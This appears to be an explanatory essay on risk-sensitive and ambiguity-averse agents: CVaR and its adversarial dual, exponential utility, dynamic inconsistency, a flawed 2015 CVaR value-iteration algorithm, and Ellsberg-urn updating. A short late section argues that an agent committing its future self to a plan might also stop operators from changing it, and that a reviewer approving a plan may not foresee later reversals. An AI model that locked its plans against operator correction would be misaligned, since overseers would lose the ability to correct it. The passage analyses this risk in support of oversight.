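$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[\xi Z]\;:\;0\le\xi\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\;\mathbb{E}_P[\xi]=1\right\}.$$

Here P is the agent's distribution and ξ gives the multiplier for each outcome. The last condition keeps the total probability at 1.

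To lower the mean as far as possible, the adversary raises the probability of the worst outcome to the cap, then the next worst, and so on until the assigned probabilities sum to 1. This happens when the outcomes covered had a total original probability of α, since α × 1/α = 1, so all better outcomes get probability zero. The resulting distribution is the worst fraction α of outcomes with their probabilities scaled up to sum to 1, and its mean is the CVaR.

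The earlier policy returns −20 with probability 0.1, 0 with probability 0.3 and +10 with probability 0.6. At α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply each probability by at most 5. It raises the probability of −20 from 0.1 to 0.5 and assigns the remaining 0.5 to the 0 outcome. The mean is then −10, the same figure as before.

A CVaR agent is therefore also a maxmin agent. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its probability in the agent's model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents the general theorem, which covers all "coherent" risk measures. If one payoff is at least as good as another in every case, a coherent measure rates it at least as high. Adding a constant to a payoff raises its rating by that constant, and multiplying a payoff by a positive factor multiplies its rating by the same factor. A weighted average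 of two payoffs is rated at least as high as the same weighted average of their ratings. Any measure with these properties equals the lowest mean payoff over some set of distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof builds the set C from essentially the same properties, so the two theories share their mathematics but differ in how they explain the set's origin.

### One budget for a whole run

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended the result to agents that act over time. They consider a run of T steps under a fixed policy. At each step t the adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors δ_t, while keeping the probabilities out of each state summing to 1. Along any one run, the product of the factors may not exceed a budget η. If C is the total cost of the run, their Proposition 1 is

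$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(C)=\sup_{\delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\eta}\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[C],$$

where P̂ is the altered set of transition probabilities. (The worst case is the highest mean here because C is a cost.)

The proof uses the fact that a run's probability is the product of its transition probabilities. If the adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor, the run's probability is multiplied by the product of those factors, so the adversary in effect chooses one multiplier for each run. These multipliers lie between 0 and η and average 1, which are the conditions in the dual form with α = 1/η. Chow and colleagues conclude that being risk-sensitive is, in this sense, equivalent to being robust to model errors.

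Suppose an agent pulls lever A twice, winning or losing 10 each time with equal probability. The total is −20 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/2 and +20 with probability 1/4, so CVaR at α = 0.5 is −10. The adversary has a budget of 2. It can double the chance of losing the first pull, which makes that loss certain, but it must then leave the second pull fair. The expected total is then −10, as the proposition requires. Spreading the budget evenly, with a factor of √2 on each loss, would lower the expected total only to −8.3. If the budget renewed at every step, the adversary could force both losses and reach −20, which is the nested CVaR and corresponds to a robust MDP with rectangularity.

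The adversary may also need a memory. Chow and colleagues write each factor as depending only on the current and next states, but Grand-Clément finds that the altered transition probabilities must in general depend on the whole history. Suppose the two pulls start from the same state, with no record of the first result, and α = 0.75. CVaR is then −6.67. An adversary with a memory can reach this value by making the first pull lose with probability 2/3, leaving the second pull fair after a loss, and forcing a loss after a win. Without a memory, the lowest value it can reach is −3.33. CVaR therefore guards against some rather strange environments, including one where a win on the first pull guarantees a loss on the second.

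The equivalence has practical uses. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generative model to produce whole runs and steered it towards runs with low returns. They then trained a policy on those runs. In simulated robotics tasks with altered physics, the policy coped better than those from the robust methods they compared it with. (The algorithm that Chow and colleagues proposed for finding the best CVaR policy has a flaw, but their proposition doesn't depend on it.)

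### Splitting the budget between models and luck

Rigter and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the CVaR of the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Their Proposition 1 gives the adversary two ways to do harm. It can multiply the prior probability of a model T by δ(T), and it can multiply the transition probabilities within that model by factors ξ_T. CVaR is then the lowest expected return the adversary can achieve subject to

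$$0\le\delta(T)\,\xi_T(s_0,a_0,s_1)\cdots\xi_T(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)\le\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

for every possible model and every run of H steps.

The proof depends on Bayes' rule. At each step the agent predicts the next state by averaging over its current belief, which it updates after every observation. The updates cancel when these predictions are multiplied along a run, so their product is the run's average probability across the models, weighted by the original prior. Altering the prior and altering the transitions therefore both reweight the same runs.

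In the taxi example, suppose traffic is heavy on one day in five and, independently, one journey in four meets a run of red lights. At α = 0.1, the adversary can multiply probabilities by a combined factor of up to 10. It can use a factor of 5 to make heavy traffic certain and a factor of 2 to raise the chance of red lights to one half. Heavy traffic and red lights then occur together on half of all journeys, instead of one in twenty. For a single pull of the levers at α = 0.5, the adversary applies its factor of 2 to the toss if the agent pulls A and to the prior if it pulls B, and the score is −10 in both cases.

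This is probably the best argument that the distinction between risk and ambiguity doesn't matter. The designer chooses one number, α, and the agent becomes cautious about bad luck, a bad environment and combinations of the two, without having to label its uncertainty as either risk or ambiguity.

### Exponential utility and relative entropy

Exponential utility leads to a similar equivalence, with a penalty in place of the cap. The adversary of Hansen and Sargent's multiplier agent pays θ times the relative entropy R(P′‖P) to replace P with P′, and the agent ranks options as an exponential-utility Bayesian does. To see why, let P\* be the distribution proportional to P·e^(−X/θ), which makes low payoffs X more likely. For any P′,

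$$\mathbb{E}_{P'}[X]+\theta R(P'\|P)=-\theta\log\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{-X/\theta}\right]+\theta R(P'\|P^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on P′, and the second is zero when P′ = P\* and positive otherwise. The adversary therefore chooses P\*, and the agent's rating equals the first term, which is the certainty equivalent for a Bayesian with utility −e^(−x/θ).

For one pull of lever A with θ = 10, the adversary raises the chance of losing from 0.50 to 0.88, which lowers the mean to −7.62. Adding the adversary's penalty of 3.28 gives a rating of −4.34.

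*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) traces this link to control theory, where researchers proved that a form of robust control is equivalent to minimising an exponential of the accumulated cost, even when the controller can observe only part of the system. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) derives the result for the transition probabilities at a single step of planning. Relative entropy adds up across steps, so the adversary's penalty for a whole run is the sum of its expected penalties at each step.

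A penalty is not quite the same as an ambiguity set. If the designer sets a limit on relative entropy, the penalty weight θ that keeps the adversary within it depends on the problem. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) describes risk sensitivity as a soft version of this robust problem, in which the designer fixes θ in advance. The adversary can then move further from the model when it has more to gain.

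*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) examines when doubts about a model and doubts about which model is true can be treated as one. The agent has several models and a prior over them. Its adversary faces a penalty with weight λ for departing from any one model and a penalty with weight ξ for departing from the prior, so lower weights mean more caution. The two penalties combine into a single relative entropy if and only if λ = ξ, because the relative entropy of a joint distribution over models and outcomes is the equally weighted sum of a part for the models and a part for the outcomes given the model. When the weights are equal, the agent rates every option as an exponential-utility Bayesian would, using only the average forecast.

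Hashidate considers an investor who gives equal weight to two forecasts. One puts the chances of a boom, a normal year and a crash at 50%, 30% and 20%, and the other at 20%, 30% and 50%. A claim pays one unit of utility in a boom. If λ and ξ are both 1, the investor values the claim at 0.250, as would an exponential-utility Bayesian who puts the chance of a boom at 35%. If λ is 1 and ξ is 3, no single coefficient reproduces all the investor's valuations. A claim on a normal year requires a coefficient of 1, because the forecasts agree about its chance, while the claim on a boom requires 1.06, because about a tenth of its variance comes from the disagreement between forecasts. An observer who compared enough claims like these could recover both λ and ξ.

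The two levers are the extreme cases, since all of A's variance comes from chance and all of B's comes from disagreement between models. With λ = ξ = 10, both are worth −4.34. If ξ falls to 5, A is still worth −4.34 but B drops to −6.63. A designer who wants an agent to be more wary of its own ignorance than of chance must give λ and ξ different values, and the equivalence then no longer holds.

### Outcomes the model leaves out

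In all of these results, the adversary reweights a distribution that the agent already has, so an event with probability zero stays at zero. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) notes that CVaR's multipliers affect only events with nonzero probability. The same limit applies to relative entropy, which is infinite if the adversary's distribution P′ allows something that the agent's distribution P rules out.

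Suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of 0 or a gamble that, according to its model, pays +10 with probability 0.9 and +1 with probability 0.1. The gamble's CVaR at α = 0.05 is 1, because the worst 5% of outcomes all pay +1. Now suppose the gamble actually has a 1% chance of paying −100, which lowers the probability of +10 to 0.89. If the model includes the −100 outcome, the worst 5% consists of 0.01 on −100 and 0.04 on +1, and CVaR falls to (0.01 × −100 + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = −19.2. If the model omits it, CVaR stays at 1 and the agent takes the gamble.

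A maxmin agent might instead allow for any disaster probability from 0 to 0.1. Its worst case has a mean of 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.9, so it takes the sure 0. The table compares the agents as the model's disaster probability changes, with that probability always subtracted from the probability of the +10 outcome.

| Model's probability of −100 | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Exponential utility, θ = 10 | Worst mean, disaster probability 0 to 0.1 |
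|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 1 | 8.6 | −1.9 |
| 0.0001 | 9.1 | 0.8 | −9.6 | −1.9 |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | −19.2 | −54.0 | −1.9 |

The middle row matters in practice because a learned model often gives unlikely events a tiny probability instead of exactly zero. The CVaR agent hardly reacts to a disaster with an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000, since the adversary can raise that probability only twentyfold, to 1 in 500. Exponential utility has no such cap, so an agent that uses it reacts strongly to the same tiny probability. Both agents ignore a disaster whose estimated probability is exactly zero.

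The example doesn't prove that maxmin is the more cautious rule. When the model includes the disaster at its true probability, the CVaR agent rates the gamble much lower than the maxmin agent does. The maxmin agent was also safe only because its ambiguity set included the disaster, whereas the set left out the jam in lever B. A designer who had thought of the disaster could have given the CVaR agent a uniform prior over disaster probabilities from 0 to 0.1. The predicted probability would then be 5%, the disaster would fill the worst 5% of outcomes, and CVaR would be −100. Refusing the gamble also gives up 8 on average at the true 1% chance of disaster.

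### Errors that repeat

Even when the model includes every outcome, a small error repeated at every step can outgrow the margin of caution that CVaR provides. Suppose the agent believes lever A is fair, but it loses 55% of the time, for an average of −1 per pull. Over 100 pulls, the fair model gives a CVaR at α = 0.05 of about −206, well below the true average total of −100. Over 1,000 pulls, CVaR is about −650, but the true average total is −1,000. Because good and bad luck partly cancel, the spread of totals grows with the square root of the number of pulls, while the expected loss from the error grows in proportion to that number.

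Raising the chance of a loss from 50% to 55% multiplies the probability of each loss by 1.1. Over a run of 32 losses, these factors multiply to about 21, which exceeds the adversary's whole budget of 20. A maxmin agent that allows loss probabilities of up to 55% has no such budget, and it rates 1,000 pulls at −1,000.

An explicit prior over models helps here. Suppose a Bayes-adaptive agent gives the bad, 55% version of the lever a prior probability of 5%. The adversary in the result by Rigter and colleagues can multiply that prior by its full factor of 20, which makes the bad version certain for every pull, so CVaR is −1,000 or lower. The adversary only has to change the model's probability once, whereas changing the luck would use up part of the factor at every toss.

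*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) argues on similar grounds that the robust approach suits a policy that will run many times, because differences between runs average out. But the robust approach may make the policy perform worse in the vast majority of cases in order to do better in one that almost never occurs.

The two approaches also respond differently to data. The designer sets α, and experience doesn't change it, but an ambiguity set built from data can shrink as the agent learns. Suppose an agent estimates the odds of lever A from past pulls, half of which lost, and uses a 95% confidence interval as its ambiguity set. The lowest mean in that set for the next pull is −1.96 after 100 pulls and −0.20 after 10,000. An agent that uses CVaR at α = 0.5 with the estimated odds rates the next pull at −10 both times. The same difference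 appears in Hashidate's model, where the parameter ξ has no effect once the agent is certain which model is true, while λ keeps its full effect. If a single loss would be intolerable, the designer needs risk aversion, because it persists as the agent learns.

### Distrust of known odds

The equivalence also fails for a single draw from Ellsberg's urn, where a CVaR agent can't have the usual preferences for red over black and for black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. With a prior that treats black and yellow symmetrically and α = 0.5, it values the bets on red and black at $0 each and the bets on red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow at $33.33 each, so it is indifferent in both choices.

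The dual form turns a CVaR agent into a maxmin agent, but with a different ambiguity set from the one that produces Ellsberg's choices. The set that produces those choices fixes the probability of red at one third and lets only the probabilities of black and yellow vary. For the CVaR agent, the adversary's factor of 2 applies to every colour, so the adversary can reduce the probability of red to zero even though the agent knows that exactly 30 balls are red. The CVaR agent therefore acts as if it distrusts all probabilities by the same factor, including those it has good reason to accept.

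*Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) gives a more general result for maxmin agents that take known odds at face value. For each event, there is a known chance of winning $1 that the agent considers as good as winning $1 if the event happens. Under a technical condition, this known chance depends only on the event's probability in a single reference model if and only if the agent's ambiguity set contains just one distribution.

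## Why CVaR agents abandon their plans

In the equivalence proofs, the agent evaluates a whole policy once, before the run begins. If a CVaR agent evaluates its options again partway through, it may no longer prefer the policy it chose. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency when the agent's goals haven't changed and its plan already allowed for everything it has since learned.

### A reversal after good news

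Suppose an agent that uses CVaR at α = 0.75 faces a fair coin flip. On tails, the agent loses 10. On heads, it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays +20 or −5 with equal probability.

Before the toss, the agent compares two plans. If it plans to take the 0, the worst three quarters of its outcomes consist of −10 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.25, so CVaR is (0.5 × −10 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.75 = −6.67. If it plans to gamble, −5 replaces the 0, and CVaR is (0.5 × −10 + 0.25 × −5) / 0.75 = −8.33. The agent therefore plans to take the 0, which has the higher CVaR.

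After the coin lands heads, the agent now scores the gamble at (0.5 × −5 + 0.25 × 20) / 0.75 = 3.33. This is above 0, so it drops the cautious plan and gambles.

Before the toss, the −10 makes up two thirds of the bad outcomes the agent averages, so the average includes only the worse half of the heads branch, where the gamble's outcome is −5. After heads, the −10 is no longer possible, and the agent averages the worst three quarters of the heads branch, which includes some of the chance of winning 20. To keep to its plan, the agent would have to switch to α = 0.5 when the coin lands heads.

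By the same reasoning, the right level for any branch is the share of its probability that falls within the worst α of the whole run. In the example, this share is 1 after tails and 0.5 after heads, which average to 0.75. An agent that keeps α fixed will therefore tend to be bolder than it planned after good news and more timid after bad news.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) works through a case of the second kind, with α = 0.1. The agent has a 90% chance of receiving 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a state where it must choose again. There it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, planning to gamble scores 0.7 and planning to take the 0 scores 0, so the agent plans to gamble. If it reaches the second choice, the gamble scores −2, so it takes the 0 instead. The earlier CVaR agent that preferred a $10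 gamble to a sure $4 only while a $100 windfall was possible would reverse its choice in the same way.

These reversals happen because CVaR violates the independence axiom. An agent that maximises expected utility can't reverse its plans this way, because the branch that didn't happen adds the same amount to every plan's score and so doesn't affect their ranking.

### Keeping the original target

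One repair is to make the agent remember what it was trying to do. CVaR has another formula that makes this easier:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{b}\left\{b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-Z,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The number b is a target, and the expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of it. Once b is fixed, the agent only has to minimise this expected shortfall. That is an expected-utility problem, so the agent has no reason to change its plan later.

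In the coin example, the best plan has a target of 0. After heads, taking the 0 gives no shortfall, while the gamble gives an average shortfall of 2.5, so an agent that keeps its target at 0 sticks to its plan. The agent that abandoned its plan had in effect raised its target from 0 to 20, because 20 is the target b that gives the gamble its score of 3.33.

The shortfall depends on the total return, so the agent has to track its reward so far. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that adding this one number to the state is enough to find the best policy for static CVaR. The policy then depends on history as well as on the agent's surroundings. With a target of 0, an agent that has already lost 10 will gamble when it meets the same choice, because its average shortfall is 7.5 if it gambles and 10 if it doesn't. Someone who sees only the current situation can't predict the agent's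 action.

The agent could instead track its remaining risk level, which would move from 0.75 to 0.5 after heads and to 1 after tails. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas accumulated reward can range much more widely. Godbout and Durand note that the same grid of risk levels therefore works in any environment, which is a large part of the method's appeal. However, the method has serious problems when an algorithm uses it to search for a policy.

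A designer can also commit the agent to its initial policy. This gives the best CVaR as measured from the start, but it can later require actions that look reckless. Gagne and Dayan computed policies for a small grid in which an agent starts at the top left. The agent receives a reward of 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. It can slip downwards on any move, and it slips twice as often when moving right as when moving left.

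At α = 0.18, the committed agent heads right from every square, even on the bottom row, although an agent that started there with the same α would head left. The committed agent keeps going because those squares already belong to the bad tail of its original plan, and within that tail it mostly cares about the average. An agent that reapplies α = 0.18 at every square also sets out for the goal, but turns back if it slips to a lower row.

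So keeping to the plan and being careful are different things. In this grid, the inconsistent agent is the one that retreats from danger.

### Nested CVaR

Nested CVaR achieves consistency by building later evaluations into earlier ones. Working backwards from the end of the run, the agent applies CVaR to the last random step, treats the result as a sure payoff, applies CVaR to the step before, and so on. Each choice already accounts for what the agent will want later, so the agent never has a reason to depart from its plan. The agent also doesn't need to track accumulated reward.

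The drawback of nested CVaR is that its pessimism compounds. Suppose an agent faces ten fair coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, with α = 0.5. Static CVaR averages the worst half of the totals, which gives −2.46. Nested CVaR counts every flip as a loss, which gives −10, a total with a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. Over 100 flips, static CVaR gives −7.96 and nested CVaR gives −100.

Adding 0.9 to each payoff makes every flip pay +1.9 or −0.1. The package then loses money only if all ten flips go badly, and even then it loses just 1. Its static CVaR is 6.54, but its nested CVaR is −1, so the nested agent turns it down.

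The score also depends on how finely the designer divides time. If the agent learned the results of all ten flips in a single step, nested CVaR would also be −2.46 for the original coins. With the same α and environment, a robot that reconsiders its position ten times a second can be far more pessimistic than one that does so once a second.

Gagne and Dayan extended their two-choice problem with a chain of unlikely events that ends in a payoff of −5. At the start, the agent has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching that payoff and a 90% chance of receiving 2. At α = 0.1, nested CVaR still carries the −5 back to the first decision, so the agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid it. In the grid, the nested agent heads for the left exit immediately.

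But nested CVaR isn't always more cautious than static CVaR. In the first coin example, the nested agent values the gamble at 3.33 after heads, as the inconsistent agent does, so it plans from the start to gamble. Nested CVaR gives that plan a score of −5.56, while static CVaR gives it −8.33. The nested agent is consistent because it adopts its later preference in advance, and in this example that preference is less cautious. Rigter describes nested CVaR as harder to interpret than static CVaR. One reason is that its score isn't the average of any fixed share of bad runs.

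Every version of CVaR equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0, so the differences between versions disappear at these extremes. The mean and the worst case are both consistent rules.

### Exponential utility

An agent with exponential utility is also consistent, and it avoids most of the bookkeeping. Since e^(−(x+y)/θ) equals e^(−x/θ) times e^(−y/θ), the reward so far multiplies the score of every option by the same factor and can't change their order. (With discounting, the agent still has to track time, because later rewards are smaller and the same θ makes it less averse to variation in them.)

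In the coin example, an agent with θ = 10 values the gamble at 1.14 after heads and accepts it, while one with θ = 5 values it at −1.57 and refuses. Before the toss, each agent prefers the same choice that it makes after heads.

| Agent | Plan before the toss | Choice after heads |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α = 0.75, recalculated after the toss | Take 0 | Gamble |
| CVaR at α = 0.75, with the original target or a commitment | Take 0 | Take 0 |
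| Nested CVaR at α = 0.75 | Gamble | Gamble |
| Exponential utility, θ = 10 | Gamble | Gamble |
| Exponential utility, θ = 5 | Take 0 | Take 0 |

One drawback of exponential utility is that it is sensitive to scale. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on choices as halving θ, so the agent with θ = 10 accepts the gamble on +20 or −5 but refuses one on +40 or −10. A CVaR agent makes the same choice at both sizes. Some designers may want the stakes to matter, but they then have to choose θ with the size of the rewards in mind. Rigter similarly complains that utility functions in general are difficult to shape to get the intended behaviour. Another drawback is that exponential utility reacts strongly to tiny probabilities of disaster.

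### An error that lasted eight years

Value iteration is a standard method that finds good policies by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a version for static CVaR that added the remaining risk level to the state. Many researchers accepted that it would find the best policy if the grid of risk levels was fine enough.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it may not, however fine the grid. The algorithm relies on a formula that splits CVaR across the possible next states s, which have probabilities p_s:

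$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(Z\mid s).$$

The weights ζ_s are the probabilities that the imaginary adversary from CVaR's dual form assigns to the next states. They add up to 1, and none may exceed p_s/α. The formula is correct for a fixed policy, but finding the best policy requires choosing the policy first and then letting the adversary choose the weights that are worst for it. Chow and colleagues reversed this order, which lets the agent pick its action after the adversary has chosen the weights.

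The counterexample by Hau and colleagues shows how this inflates the score. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first, it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and +100 with probability 0.6. The second pays 10. At α = 0.5, planning to take the 0 has a CVaR of 0 and planning to gamble has a CVaR of −14, so the best possible score is 0.

Value iteration returns 4. If the agent takes the 0, the adversary should put all its weight on the first state. But this raises the remaining risk level there to 1, and the algorithm then lets the agent switch to the gamble, which has a mean of 40. The adversary therefore does best by putting 60% of its weight on the first state, since the total is then 4 whichever action the agent takes. No real policy achieves this score, because the adversary is imaginary and a real agent can't observe its choice before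 acting.

The error can also make the algorithm choose a bad policy. In a second example, with three actions and α = 0.5, the algorithm selects a policy for which it calculates a CVaR of 100. The policy's true CVaR is 0, and another action would have given 50. Hau and colleagues show that there is no upper limit on this loss.

They suspect that others missed the problem because the formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. They found the error in several later papers, including the one in which Rigter and colleagues extended the algorithm to Bayes-adaptive MDPs without a proof. They note that it also affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Rigter and colleagues' result about an adversary that alters both the prior and the transitions still holds, because it concerns a fixed policy. Algorithms that track accumulated reward don't have this flaw. A similar method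 also works for the value at risk, because its formula takes a maximum over the weights, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter.

Godbout and Durand explain the failure in terms of the risk levels. The algorithm evaluates a policy correctly only if the levels along each run multiply to the weight that the true worst case gives that run, average correctly at each step, and match the levels at which the policy takes the actions it took. The algorithm's score is never too low, but it is too high when no set of levels can meet all three conditions.

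In the three-action example, the selected policy receives 0 from the first state and 200 from the second. The true worst case puts all the probability on the first state, which requires a risk level of 1 there. But the policy takes the zero-reward action only at risk levels of 0.5 or below. At a level of 1 it would take a different action, so the algorithm never evaluates the selected policy's true worst case. Instead, it keeps the original probabilities and reports the average of 0 and 200.

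Godbout and Durand then use the same example to prove that no policy based only on the state and the remaining risk level can be optimal for every initial risk level in this MDP, whichever algorithm produces it. The best action in the first state is different for each of the initial levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the remaining level on reaching that state is 0.5 under all three best policies. Such a policy would therefore have to take three different actions in the same situation. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each intended level.

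### A method from 2026

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, returned to tracking accumulated reward and removed some practical obstacles. Their agent carries a budget, the amount it can still lose before its total falls below the target. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent receives no learning signal until the end of the run, when it finds out the shortfall. The recursion also works only if the starting guess comes from a narrow class of functions. Among bounded functions, its only solution is zero everywhere, which gives the agent no guidance on how to act.

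Muni and colleagues penalize the agent for each increase in the shortfall when it happens. Ignoring discounting, suppose the agent starts with a budget of 5 and loses 3, then 4, then 1. The first loss brings no penalty because 2 of the budget remains. The second exceeds the remaining budget by 2, so the penalty is 2, and the third adds 1. The penalties total 3, the same shortfall that the older method would have calculated at the end. With discounting, each update of the new recursion moves any two bounded guesses closer together, so it converges to the right answer from any bounded starting guess.

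The budget can take any value in a range, so the algorithm rounds it to a grid. When rewards are never positive, always rounding the budget down gives a score no higher than the true CVaR of the resulting policy, and always rounding up gives an upper bound on the best possible CVaR. The gap between the two shrinks as the grid becomes finer. For safety, a score that may be too low is much better than the inflated one from the 2015 algorithm.

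A single run of the algorithm covers all risk levels. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Godbout and Durand, because the policy depends on the budget rather than the remaining risk level, and each initial risk level has its own starting budget.

The evidence that the method works in practice is still small in scale. Muni and colleagues tested a planning version and a version that learned from experience, using 5,000 budget values, on a simulated robot crossing a grid. Each step cost 1 and each crater cost 10. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and preferred a longer route. The two versions agreed closely except for α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred route changes. The method still needs testing with neural networks, which larger problems would require.

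### Approved plans and bound successors

Someone who approves the cautious plan in the first coin example expects the agent to lose nothing after heads, but half of the runs that reach the choice end in a loss of 5. The agent did not conceal anything, and its reward and α have not changed. A reviewer who reads the plan, or who checks only its CVaR from the start, won't catch this, but a test that puts the agent at the later choice and lets it decide again would reveal it.

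After bad news, an inconsistent agent tends to retreat, which may waste resources but is often what an operator would want. Its behavior after good news is more worrying, because it then takes a chance that it had planned to pass up. A consistent agent needs watching too, because it may be nearly indifferent to risk once a run has gone badly. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses the splitting formula only to explain a policy that another method has already found, by working out which risk level each later decision corresponds to. An operator could use this to see that an agent that started at α = 0.1 is now acting at α = 1.

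An agent that can foresee its own reversal also has a motive to prevent it. Before the toss, the CVaR agent scores −6.67 if it will take the 0 and −8.33 if it will gamble, so it would pay up to 1.67 to have the gamble removed. After heads, it would pay up to 3.33 to have the gamble back. A trader could charge it 1.60 to remove the gamble and 3.30 to restore it, and the agent would end up with the gamble it could have had for free. This only works if the agent doesn't foresee buying the gamble back. Gagne and Dayan mention both abandoned resolutions and expensive commitments as drawbacks of inconsistency.

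Commitments could be a bigger problem than wasted money. An agent that stops its later self from changing the plan may also stop its operators from changing it, since the same restriction may bind both. This is an argument about incentives rather than a finding. The agent would need to model and restrict its own future choices, and the small agents in these studies can do neither.

It is safer for the designer to bind the agent to its plan, by storing the original target and the reward so far where operators can read and change them. Those numbers must be preserved through interruptions, because if the system restarts after the coin has landed heads and recalculates CVaR from that point, it will gamble.

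## Why ambiguity-averse agents abandon their plans

A maxmin agent can also abandon its plans, even though it updates every prior by Bayes' rule. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, this can happen when news arrives between the plan and the choice.

### The urn with news

The urn again holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown split. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow, and then the agent bets on red or black for a $100 prize. A yellow ball pays nothing in one version of the game and $100 in the other, whichever colour the agent bets on. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) analyses the same game with different colours and a larger urn.

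The agent's bet makes no difference if the ball is yellow, so it only needs to plan for the announcement "not yellow". In the version where yellow pays, planning to bet on black amounts to holding a bet on black-or-yellow, which wins with probability 2/3 whatever the split between black and yellow. If the agent plans to bet on red instead, it effectively holds red-or-yellow, and its probability of winning could be as low as 1/3. The maxmin agent therefore plans to bet on black.

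Now it hears that the ball is not yellow. If the urn contains b black balls, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{30}{30+b},\qquad P(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{b}{30+b}.$$

As b rises from 0 to 60, the chance of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the chance of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected payoff is now $33.33 for red and $0 for black, so the agent drops its plan and bets on red. An agent sure that between 20 and 40 balls are black does the same, because the lowest chance of winning is 43% for red and 40% for black.

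Before the announcement, the agent didn't need to worry about a shortage of black balls, because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones, which also paid. The announcement removes this hedge.

In the version where yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red and keeps to it. But once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the two versions have the same possible balls, bets and prizes. An agent that considers only what can still happen must therefore bet on the same colour in both, while Ellsberg's pattern requires red in one and black in the other. No rule for updating the priors can avoid this if the agent ignores what yellow would have paid. *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) describes the general conflict, in which an agent that is sensitive to ambiguity has to give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, the principle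 that a choice should not depend on past choices, forgone payoffs or events that did not occur.

An alternative to updating every prior is maximum-likelihood updating, where the agent keeps only the priors that made the news most probable. "Not yellow" is most probable if the urn has no yellow balls, so the agent concludes that there are 60 black ones and bets on black in both versions. It now keeps its plan in the version where yellow pays and breaks it in the version where yellow pays nothing.

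People who are not averse to ambiguity may reason in a similar way, so changing a bet after the news does not necessarily show ambiguity aversion. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2025) describes someone who is at first indifferent between the colours but takes "not yellow" as a sign that black balls outnumber yellow ones, and so prefers black. A Bayesian who considers every split of black and yellow balls equally likely also raises their estimate of the number of black balls, from 30 to about 35, but still thinks the ball already drawn is equally likely to be red or black. The paper cites an experiment in which about one in five ambiguity-neutral people violated dynamic consistency.

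### Dilation and unwanted news

The agent knew at the start that the chance of red was exactly 1/3. After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, it thinks the chance could be anything from 1/3 to 1. True and relevant news has made the agent less sure of the odds, which statisticians call dilation.

Dilation can happen whatever the news turns out to be. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, hides it, and draws a ball from a second urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. They then announce whether the two results "match", meaning heads with black or tails with white. If q is the unknown chance of black, the chance of heads becomes q after a match and 1 − q after a mismatch. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, either announcement widens the chance of heads from exactly 1/2 to the full range from 0 to 1. To the maxmin agent, a bet that pays $100 on heads is worth $50 before the announcement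 and nothing after it.

If the agent could then sell the bet for $1, it would. An agent that foresees this would pay up to $49 not to hear the announcement.

The three-colour urn creates the same aversion to information. When yellow pays, an agent that hasn't heard the news bets on black and values that bet at $66.67. If it hears the news first, it will bet on red, which it values beforehand at only $33.33. It would therefore pay up to $33.33 to avoid the news, or up to $11.11 if it is sure there are between 20 and 40 black balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had this kind of behaviour in mind when they called the consequences of ambiguity aversion absurd.

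Galanis proves that an agent always welcomes free information if and only if it satisfies half of dynamic consistency. This half requires that if the agent would prefer one option to another after some news, and the two options pay the same if the news is different, it also prefers that option beforehand.

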